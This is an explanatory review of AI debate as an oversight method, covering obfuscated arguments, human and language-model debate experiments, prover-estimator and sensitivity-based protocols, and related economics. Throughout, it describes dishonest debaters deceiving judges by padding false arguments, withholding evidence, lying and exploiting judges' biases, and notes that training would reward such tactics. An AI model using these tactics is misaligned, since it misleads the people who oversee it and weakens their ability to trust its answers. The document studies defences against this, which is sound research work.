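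Their evidence that this works is a set of constructed examples rather than a measured success rate. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, they replied that they had not done so systematically. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater had easier ways to cause confusion. It mattered more once other rule changes had prevented those.

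### Why neither rule for unfound flaws works

The honest debater in the RSA example can say, "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them must be." But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The two debates look almost alike to the judge, so under any rule for deciding them, the critic either wins both or loses both.

| Rule | Long argument for a true answer | Long argument for a false answer |
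|---|---|---|
| The critic loses unless it finds the flaw | Succeeds, correctly | Succeeds, wrongly |
| The argument fails if the critic insists that it has a flaw somewhere | Fails, wrongly | Fails, correctly |

Requiring the critic to find the flaw in an argument sacrifices soundness, because a self-interested debater will pad a false answer with steps until nobody can find the mistake. Accepting the critic's word that a flaw exists sacrifices completeness, because a self-interested critic will object to every long argument, and the debate can then establish only what fits into a short one.

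Letting the critic state a probability doesn't help much. In the RSA example, one side says a claim is certain and the other says it is 99.9 per cent likely, and few judges could tell which estimate is better. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments to see what judges would face. Each argument already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was expanded. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

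Checking steps at random separates a sound argument from an obfuscated one only if the judge checks most of them, because the obfuscated argument may have only one bad step. A developer who can check that many steps doesn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate human judgement could check every step. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time would let the judge answer only questions in MA, the class for which a fast algorithm using random numbers can check a written proof. MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem.

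The judge might have other grounds for trusting one side. In the RSA case, the honest debater could explain that a proof about primality testing is easy to check and a search for factors is not, so failing to find a flaw in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't think the RSA argument itself would defeat a debate, but they doubt that the reply works in general. A physicist may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a needlessly messy way, but this sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson step by step. They believe there are many more questions on which an expert can rightly be 90 per cent confident than questions on which the expert could write out an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence.

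Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an agenda in which such debates may end undecided, so the judge does not have to reward either side. This protects the judge from false conclusions but leaves the question unanswered. Prover-estimator debate instead tries to remove the incentive to obfuscate.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Later experiments with people mostly measured whether debates made judges more accurate. When one debater has to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest side's win rate. Several teams used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories. Judges can't answer them from general knowledge, and the right answers are known.

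Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Writers earned a bonus of 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, and 10 cents each time a judge chose a right one they had defended. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer, with the story in front of them. Showing judges short excerpts chosen by the writers raised their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. Accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with the excerpts as well, and 68 to 72 per cent with both the excerpts and the arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option.

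The debaters who wrote those arguments did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments and 72.2 per cent with them. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers and encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, the arguments made almost no difference.

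*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear gain in judges' accuracy from debate on the same kind of question. The judges saw none of the story except short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. They could ask questions and decided when to stop. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The debates revealed only about 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

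These studies differed in several ways, including the debaters' skill and the number of rounds, so the results do not show which difference mattered. The judge's access to the story is a plausible explanation for the different results. A judge who can't search the text needs the arguments more, because they depend on each debater to expose what the other leaves out. In consultancy there is no opponent to do this, and 52 per cent of the judges' mistakes there involved a dishonest consultant withholding the decisive evidence.

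Michael and colleagues also tied rewards to the judge's confidence. Each debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The judge scored the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who declared 50–50 at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges of debates averaged −0.89, while judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, so by this measure the latter would have done better to ignore the consultants. Even the debate score is only slightly better than −1, because the judges were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90 per cent.

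Some of the mistakes in debates had simple causes. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could reply to each other. In 46 per cent, the honest debater, who was defending the right answer, failed to use important evidence from the story. At least one honest debater told a deliberate lie because it seemed likely to help, although judges usually turned sharply against anyone they caught lying.

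The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and kept human judges. The models wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The judges were somewhat underconfident. In debates where they could not question the debaters, discarding verdicts below 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of the remaining verdicts were right.

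Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Verified quotations make the honest side's task much easier than it would be in a dispute about physics, where both debaters can draw on the same true facts and the lie is in the reasoning.

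### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a topic on which people hold stronger views than they do on an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultants. The judges answered before and after each discussion, across a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

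| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Most of the difference between the groups comes from consultancy, which misled the mainstream judges and slightly helped the sceptics. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges still had the right answer afterwards only 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. Sound general views about the pandemic did little to protect judges from a one-sided case on a specific claim. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point gap between debate and consultancy was small enough to be chance. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference,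 Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and put debate's overall advantage at 4 to 10 points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, had 507 participants judge one case each on less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger flights. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

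The rise in accuracy with debate is statistically significant, but a final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is a weak basis for an incentive to be honest. With about a hundred judges in each condition, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so the experiment does not establish that the honest side wins more than half the time. The debate and consultancy groups also started at different levels of accuracy, and the nine-point gap between them at the end could easily be chance. Debate moved judges in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough to make honesty the better strategy in the payoff table for two debaters.

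Combining judges' answers improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped participants and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent. A vote cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, so it weakens the incentive to lie when a lie deceives only some of them.

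### People and AI models as judges

Training a model requires far more verdicts than people can give, so another model will have to give most of them. Khan and colleagues gave people and language models the same task and found that people were more accurate under every protocol.

| Protocol | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
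| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points for both human and model judges, while consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for models. People were apparently much better at getting the truth from a single adviser, and adding an opponent made up for much of the models' weakness at this.

People lose this lead when the debates are about real-world claims. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, at 69.8 per cent against 70.1. When Rahman and colleagues gave it personas that copied their participants' backgrounds and beliefs, it reached 78.5 per cent. The title of the 2026 study seems to contradict this because it refers to improvement rather than final accuracy. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop may be due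 to chance. Both still finished well above the human judges, probably because their training data contained many of the facts. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

That fall is the most worrying result for incentives. The small model could answer many of the questions correctly without a debate, but the debates led it to wrong answers, so a debater rewarded according to its verdicts would have had no reason to prefer the truth. Debate seems to help AI judges most when it gives them evidence they lack, such as details from a story they haven't read, and least when a much stronger debater argues against an answer they would already get right. The 2026 paper offers a similar explanation but did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debater.

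### How far people can stand in for stronger debaters

Human debaters are most informative when they find ways to exploit the rules. A few people working for some months came up with evasion and shifting definitions. Neither tactic requires unusual intelligence, so a model rewarded for winning could find them too. It could also find obfuscated arguments, which need only a supply of plausible sub-claims. Barnes and Christiano suggest that models might be better at making such arguments than people, who aren't naturally good at it.

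People's failure to break a set of debate rules is weaker evidence than their success. Michael and colleagues say their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, in which case part of the judges' 84 per cent accuracy came from the dishonest side's mistakes. Transcripts can't rule this out, because a reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. Machines can search for such strategies more thoroughly than people can. The search algorithm in the 2018 digits game tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, and a model in training can learn from millions of games and pick up habits of the judge that no person would notice. A student on a debate team gets one attempt at each argument and may see a few dozen verdicts in a season.

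Human results also provide little evidence about which side would gain more from greater skill. Michael and colleagues compared their students with GPT-4, which was a clumsy debater in 2023 and often repeated quotations it had already used. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time when GPT-4 debated and 84 per cent when people did. In consultancy, they were right 80 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 74 per cent with people, mainly because people were better liars. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, and dishonest GPT-4 consultants only 13 per cent. The pattern favours debate, but the differences between human and AI debaters are small for samples of this size, and two levels of skill are too few to establish a trend.

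People are also poor models of self-interested debaters. The students competed for places on a leaderboard, the backtracking version of cross-examination relied on their good faith, and Parrish and colleagues' writers worked for bonuses of a few cents. None of them had much to gain from spending weeks studying a particular judge's weaknesses. A training algorithm exploits such weaknesses by default, because it reinforces whatever wins, even if no one understands why it worked.

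## Rules for debaters who cannot find every flaw

Rules that reward the critic for finding a flaw are weak against obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can tell which part is false. Two later protocols don't require the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the critic estimates how likely each part is to be true. In fractional block sensitivity debate, the critic uses a formula to pick a part at random. Both protocols protect the judge from obfuscated arguments, but they also reject some correct ones.

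An earlier idea, from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, was to expose the bluff directly. Suppose Alice claims to know that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor of a large number. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch the copy if it claims knowledge it doesn't have. This works only if Bob can make up problems that he can answer and that look just like the ones in the debate, but for some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, making up a solved example is as hard as solving one. The copy could also say that it doesn't know, and it was unclear how to prove from this that Alice was bluffing about the original number.

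### Betting against the estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator debate protocol in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. In this protocol, Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
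3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely each combination of true and false parts is.
4. Alice picks one part. Bob's probability for it becomes her next target, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. When the parts are small enough, a person judges the one that Alice picked.

Alice collects rewards at three points, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Let d be the number of splits, and let ρ be a number above one that the developer fixes in advance.

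- **Her answer.** A random draw produces a yes or no using Bob's first probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1).
- **Each split.** A random draw decides which parts are true, using Bob's new probabilities. Let C be 1 if the claim follows from those parts and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice receives s(C − p)/ρ^k, where s is +1 if she called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The number k counts down from d at the first split to 1 at the last.
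- **The final judgement.** Alice receives s(H − p), where H is 1 if the person finds the last part true and 0 otherwise.

The second reward tests whether Bob's probabilities agree with each other. If he gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and then gives its parts probabilities that imply 0.7 for the whole claim, Alice can call the 0.2 too low and gain from the difference. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses more if he is caught late than he could have gained earlier.

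### A flaw hidden in three ledgers

Suppose Alice says that a company's accounts are right, which is true only if all three of its ledgers are right. The bank balance shows that exactly one ledger is wrong, but neither debater can find the error. A person has time to check only one ledger.

Under the older rules, Bob has to choose which ledger to challenge. He picks a sound ledger two times out of three, so Alice wins two thirds of the debates in which her claim is false.

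Under the new rules, with one split and ρ set to 3, Bob gives the accounts a probability of 0 of being right. He then says that exactly one ledger is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong, so each has a 2/3 chance of being right. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing at the split. She picks a ledger and must say whether 2/3 is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 1/3 when the ledger is right, which happens two times out of three, and loses 2/3 when it is wrong, so her average is zero. Her average is also zero if she says it is too high. If she had admitted that the accounts were wrong, she would have agreed with Bob's first estimate and received 1/9.

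The table gives Alice's average reward for each answer, assuming that she plays as well as she can afterwards.

| Situation | Alice says "right" | Alice says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts are right, and Bob says so | 1/9 | 0 |
| Accounts are right, but Bob pretends that one ledger is wrong | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| One ledger is wrong, and neither debater knows which | 0 | 1/9 |
| One ledger is wrong, but only Alice knows this, and Bob thinks all three are right | 10/9 | 1 |

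In every row, Alice earns 1/9 more by agreeing with Bob's first estimate. The later rounds give Bob a reason to make that estimate accurate. In the second row, he loses at least 1/3 if he bluffs but 1/9 if he is honest. Alice can do better in that row by agreeing with the bluff and exposing it afterwards, so honesty is not her dominant strategy, though it becomes her best choice once Bob responds sensibly.

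The last row shows how the protocol fails if Alice knows more than Bob. Bob loses heavily but can't correct an estimate he doesn't know is wrong, and Alice gets extra reward for giving the same wrong estimate. Irving, replying to a reader who asked about such cases, wrote that the protocol needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition. He suggested using similar models for the two roles and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. The condition fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

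### Why the argument must be stable

Now suppose there are 1,000 ledgers and all of them are right. Bob claims that exactly one is wrong and gives each a 0.999 probability of being right. If ρ is still 3, Alice loses her reward of 1/9 for a true answer and can win back only 0.001 at the end, because Bob's estimate for any one ledger is nearly correct. Bob's bluff therefore succeeds, and Alice, the honest prover, has no way to punish it.

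Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated. For the 1,000 ledgers, an error probability of 0.001 in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ has to be 1,000. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4.

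If the developer set ρ to 1,000 for the ledgers, Bob's bluff would lose him more points than it gained. But a true answer would earn Alice only a millionth of a point, while the last judgement can move her score by nearly a whole point. Training would need an enormous number of debates to detect the difference. With a small ρ, on the order of ρ^d debates are enough.

The 2025 preprint stated the condition using the probability of each part given the parts before it, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, replaced these conditional probabilities with the overall probability of each part, and joined the paper as authors.

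### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives each player a guarantee. If Alice can answer every part that may come up and her splits are ρ-stable, one fixed honest strategy earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. The other guarantee covers every possible Alice, including one who makes unstable arguments out of parts that nobody can answer. For each such Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward down to

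(the share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error term that can be made smaller by giving Bob more computation. Wrong answers therefore earn Alice almost nothing on average.

Bob can succeed without finding the flaws because he only needs to give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true answers. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers, he adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test, and the process repeats. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step correction limits the number of adjustments, and the limit doesn't depend on how large a model Alice is.

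Nobody could run this procedure, because each shift uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him another way. According to AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, the existence proof depends on an exponential-time algorithm, and this is probably unavoidable.

Bob may also need a lot of computation. The bound on the size of his computation is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of parts in each split and n is the length of the question. With three parts, three splits, ρ = 3 and a target of 95 per cent correct answers, this comes to about 900 billion times the length of the question, before constant factors. This is only an upper bound, so a real estimator might need far less. But the factor 2^(3q) restricts the proof to splits into a few parts, because it reaches about a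 billion with ten parts.

A second theorem combines the two guarantees. Alice chooses her strategy first, and at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that two conditions each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. The conditions are that Alice can answer the parts and that her splits are stable. In the example with a target of 95 per cent, each condition may fail on at most one question in 8,100, which is a strict requirement for a training set of ordinary questions.

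The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. The theorem doesn't rule out an Alice who is right 95 per cent of the time but makes all her mistakes on the same topic.

Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training him for several steps each time Alice changes, so that she always faces a nearly best reply. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried training language models to play the game. In theory, a developer can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she often answers wrongly or lacks stable arguments. But a high reward is reassuring only if Bob is playing well, because in the ledger example Alice earns the most when Bob is badly mistaken.

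### Beth Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which implies that the protocol avoids obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Her reason is that a developer could always protect the judge by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is doing so without rejecting honest arguments that are long and delicate. Barnes had meant the original problem as this problem of completeness, and she doesn't think the new protocol solves the examples in the 2020 post.

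One way the problem might still be manageable, in her view, is that it may rarely arise. This could be because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims, or because debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for anything they know. She thinks there are easy counterexamples to the second explanation, though perhaps not many. One, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may be confident about what a sentence means without having a compact argument that a person could check.

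The other is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. A mathematician who understands a proof about primality testing can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is wrong, but someone who claims that 1,000 ranges contain no factor has no such understanding of the ranges. If a protocol could separate these cases, it could accept large, unstable arguments that the debaters understand.

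Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. He said the team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case, asked whether the result should still significantly change the views of people who had not already seen obfuscation as purely a completeness problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way.

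They disagree little about the mathematics. Prover-estimator debate improves on a rule that rejects every long argument, because it lets a long argument succeed if it is stable. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem does not address. A comment on the earlier post about oracles gives some reason for optimism. It suggests that obfuscation requires spreading the possible error over many parts, which is easy with the factors of a number but may often be hard. For example, a false translation might soon contradict itself.

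### Choosing a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each one is true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses immediately, or draws one part at random and contests it. Alice then splits that part, and they repeat the process until they reach a part that a person can judge. Alice wins if the person agrees with her about that part.

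Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can draw one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking one she lied about.

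If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could reverse the majority. A random check would find that lie only one time in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive and win without checking any of the papers.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to other ways of combining parts. Bob gives each part a weight of zero or more, so that any set of parts whose errors would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts. In the first example, it takes at least 17 errors to reverse the result, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second, each of the 50 papers gets a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

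Bob picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she lied about have a combined weight of at least 1. So if the total weight of all the parts is at most ρ, Bob picks a part she lied about with probability at least 1/ρ. ρ is also the stability parameter of prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols accept the same arguments.

In a debate with several levels, these chances multiply across the levels. Suppose whether a paper supports the claim depends on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 observations. The lowest level then has 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 claims. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, each run of the debate has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of ending on a lie. The chance that N separate runs all miss is at most (63/64)^N, which falls below 1 per cent at 293 runs.

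| | 66 of 99 at each level | 50 of 99 at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest lies that reverse a majority | 17 | 1 |
| Chance of hitting a lie at one level | At least 1/4 | At least 1/50 |
| Chance over three levels | At least 1/64 | At least 1/125,000 |
| Runs for 99 per cent confidence | 293 | About 576,000 |

Splitting an argument in smaller steps doesn't make it less sensitive. A contract of about 1,000 clauses that must all be acceptable has a sensitivity of about 1,000 if Alice splits it all at once. If she keeps dividing it in half, each split has a sensitivity of 2, but reaching single clauses takes ten rounds, and the sensitivities multiply to 2^10, or 1,024.

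The calculation assumes that the person at the end never makes a mistake. An honest Alice would then win all 293 runs, so the judge can reject an answer after a single loss. But if people misjudge 1 per cent of the lowest-level claims at random, she has only about a 5 per cent chance of winning all 293. The judge could allow a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose about 1 per cent of her runs and a dishonest one might lose as little as about 2.5 per cent, so the judge would need on the order of a thousand runs to tell them apart reliably. Asking several people about each final claim would help if their mistakes were independent. In general, the chance of a wrong verdict has to be well below 1/ρ^d, which becomes harder to achieve as debates get deeper.

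### Honesty on each question

Li and colleagues prove that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice with a true claim and a suitable set of splits wins every run, whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob can use his sampling formula to catch her with the stated probability against any strategy, so he doesn't have to study her first or adapt when she changes.

This is easier to achieve in training than the Stackelberg condition. A prover-estimator Bob who was well matched to an earlier version of Alice may be poorly matched to the current one, and until he adapts, she is rewarded for errors that he misses. The sampling formula can't go out of date in this way. Li and colleagues also argue that training towards dominant strategies is generally more stable.

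The guarantee also applies to each question separately. Under an average guarantee, Alice can answer a rare kind of question wrongly if she does well on the rest. Under the sampling rule, a false answer to any question loses a run with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The incentive to answer truthfully in a single run can still be small. At a depth of three with ρ equal to 4, Alice may win 63 out of 64 runs with a false answer, so a developer would have to base the reward on many runs or accept a weak training signal.

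Bob also has less to do. Once everyone has agreed on how the parts combine, the judge could run a short program to do his calculation and draw a part. This makes the protocol similar to the spot checks in the single-prover methods of Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues show that, for a single split, the robustness those checks require is the special case of bounded sensitivity in which every part has the same weight.

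Bob's role is so limited that he can't use what he knows, such as which clause of the 1,000-clause contract is unacceptable. Alice loses with that contract even if every clause is fine, because her argument is too sensitive. The older rules are better than the sampling rule unless the critic can't find the flaw.

### A limit on every black-box protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat human judgement as a black box and combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, which sees the whole tree of claims and can question Alice freely. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the lowest-level claims are all different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d judgements.

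The proof places the lie where the checker is least likely to look. If the checker reads ten papers to test the claim that rests on 50 of 99, then however it chooses them, at least one of the 50 has no more than a one-in-five chance of being read. If that paper is the false one, the checker will usually miss it. The full proof applies the same reasoning at every level of the tree.

For three levels with a sensitivity of 4, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 63 judgements, compared with the protocol's 293 runs. For the contract with 1,000 clauses, it needs at least 980. These numbers include both the judgements people make and those Bob predicts for himself. The 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras already let a person judge a single disputed clause, but only after Bob has gone through the rest. New debate rules can shift this work from people to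 models but can't eliminate it.

Single-prover methods have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that these methods cannot work for every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box, the checker has to verify every answer.

A better protocol would therefore need to use some knowledge of how human judgement works internally. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could have the full access to human judgement that Shamir's proof has to a formula, because this would mean reading the code behind that judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough. A trained critic might justify one, since it has learned patterns in what people accept and may be able to pick out a suspicious clause without considering them all. The bound doesn't apply to a critic with this kind of knowledge,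 but there is no proof that it would find flaws reliably.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Both protocols suit conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal arguments as examples. They also use software engineering to show how an unstable argument could be made more stable. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug in a large change to a program but may know which sections look risky. If Alice provides many tests of the program, Bob can doubt any one of them and still conclude that the program probably works. If she instead puts everything into one enormous function, he can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show which probabilities are too low.

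Mathematical proofs are the clearest examples of unstable arguments, because one false step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Alice to prove the mathematical parts in a form that a program such as Lean can check, and using debate for the rest. This would work less well for the many arguments that mix exact reasoning with claims supported by plenty of evidence. AISI expects that most real computations contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may begin by interpreting a vague question, and if that interpretation is wrong, no amount of later evidence will correct the answer. AISI hopes that accidental mistakes at such points do less damage than deliberate ones, so that guarding against deliberate mistakes would require less stability. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a theorem.

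Barnes points out that the argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that adding evidence to make it more stable also makes it longer. Irving adds that Alice has to be able to answer its parts. Shamir's method can always create redundant evidence by rewriting a problem in terms of polynomials, but the debaters might be unable to tell whether any of the new claims were true.

The 2025 version of the theory proposed a general way to build stable arguments by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a blog post by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines the weak point in this proposal, which is that the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent. The corrected definition allows errors to be related in any way, so the theorem no longer needs independence. But the choice of evidence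 can still cause the same problem. If all of Alice's 66 papers use the same faulty dataset and a person reading any one of them wouldn't notice, every check will favour her, and her argument will be stable even though its conclusion may be false.

A consistent bias in human judgement causes similar trouble. One reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice could choose parts on which people's judgements contradict each other, and Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with those judgements or for giving inconsistent estimates. Irving accepted that this was a serious problem.

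Nobody has measured how many useful questions have stable arguments. Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters have a mathematics textbook and the judge doesn't. They debate whether the book uses a certain theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau chose this task as a stand-in for research advice, and he was unsure what would count as independent evidence there.

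### Questions without a stable argument

If Alice knows the right answer to a question but has only an unstable argument for it, she can't rely on winning. Under the sampling rule, she loses if Bob shows that her split is too sensitive. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can easily cast doubt on her answer. A single stable argument would be enough, so training rewards her for looking for one, though for some questions she may not be able to find it.

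Buhl and colleagues treat this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because in their account the protocol returns no answer to such questions. This is clearest under the sampling rule, where Bob's objection identifies the question and a developer can discard it. It is less clear in prover-estimator debate, where a developer can tell from the rewards whether Alice is doing well on average, but not which individual questions are unanswerable. AISI is more cautious and notes that where no perfect answer exists, the current theorems give no guarantee and "the debate could output anything".

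This matters if the developer plans to keep only Alice's first answer after training. If she loses with every answer to a certain kind of question, the verdicts give her no reason to prefer the true one, but she will still answer users who ask. AISI proposes looking for a weaker guarantee, that Alice gives her honest best guess when she can't establish the correct answer. Under its first attempt at a definition, no small computation using Alice's own abilities should be much better than chance at telling her correct runs from her incorrect ones. If Alice met this standard, she could still be wrong, but she wouldn't be hiding a mistake she could recognise.

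## What economics says about judging between interested parties

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how someone should decide a question when the only people who know the facts have a stake in the decision. Their models mostly assume that everyone can work out what follows from what they know, so the difficulty comes from the informed parties' interests rather than from limits on computation. How much the decision-maker learns depends mainly on what the parties can prove and who can contradict them.

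### When talk is all the judge has

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. Suppose an adviser knows the right size of a budget, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The manager wants to set the budget at the right size, but the adviser wants it 10 higher. If the manager believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them.

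The adviser can still convey some information. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser says only "below 30" or "above 30", and the manager sets the budget at 15 or 65. When the right size is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is halfway between the two budgets, and so is indifferent between them. The adviser prefers 15 when the right size is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, and so tells the truth in both cases. If the adviser wanted 25 more than the right size instead of 10 more, no message would be believable.

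Debaters who care only about the verdict are worse than this adviser, because each wants its own side to win whatever the truth is. Each can make the same claims when its side is wrong as when it is right. If the judge had only the debaters' talk to go on, adding a second debater with the opposite aim would not help.

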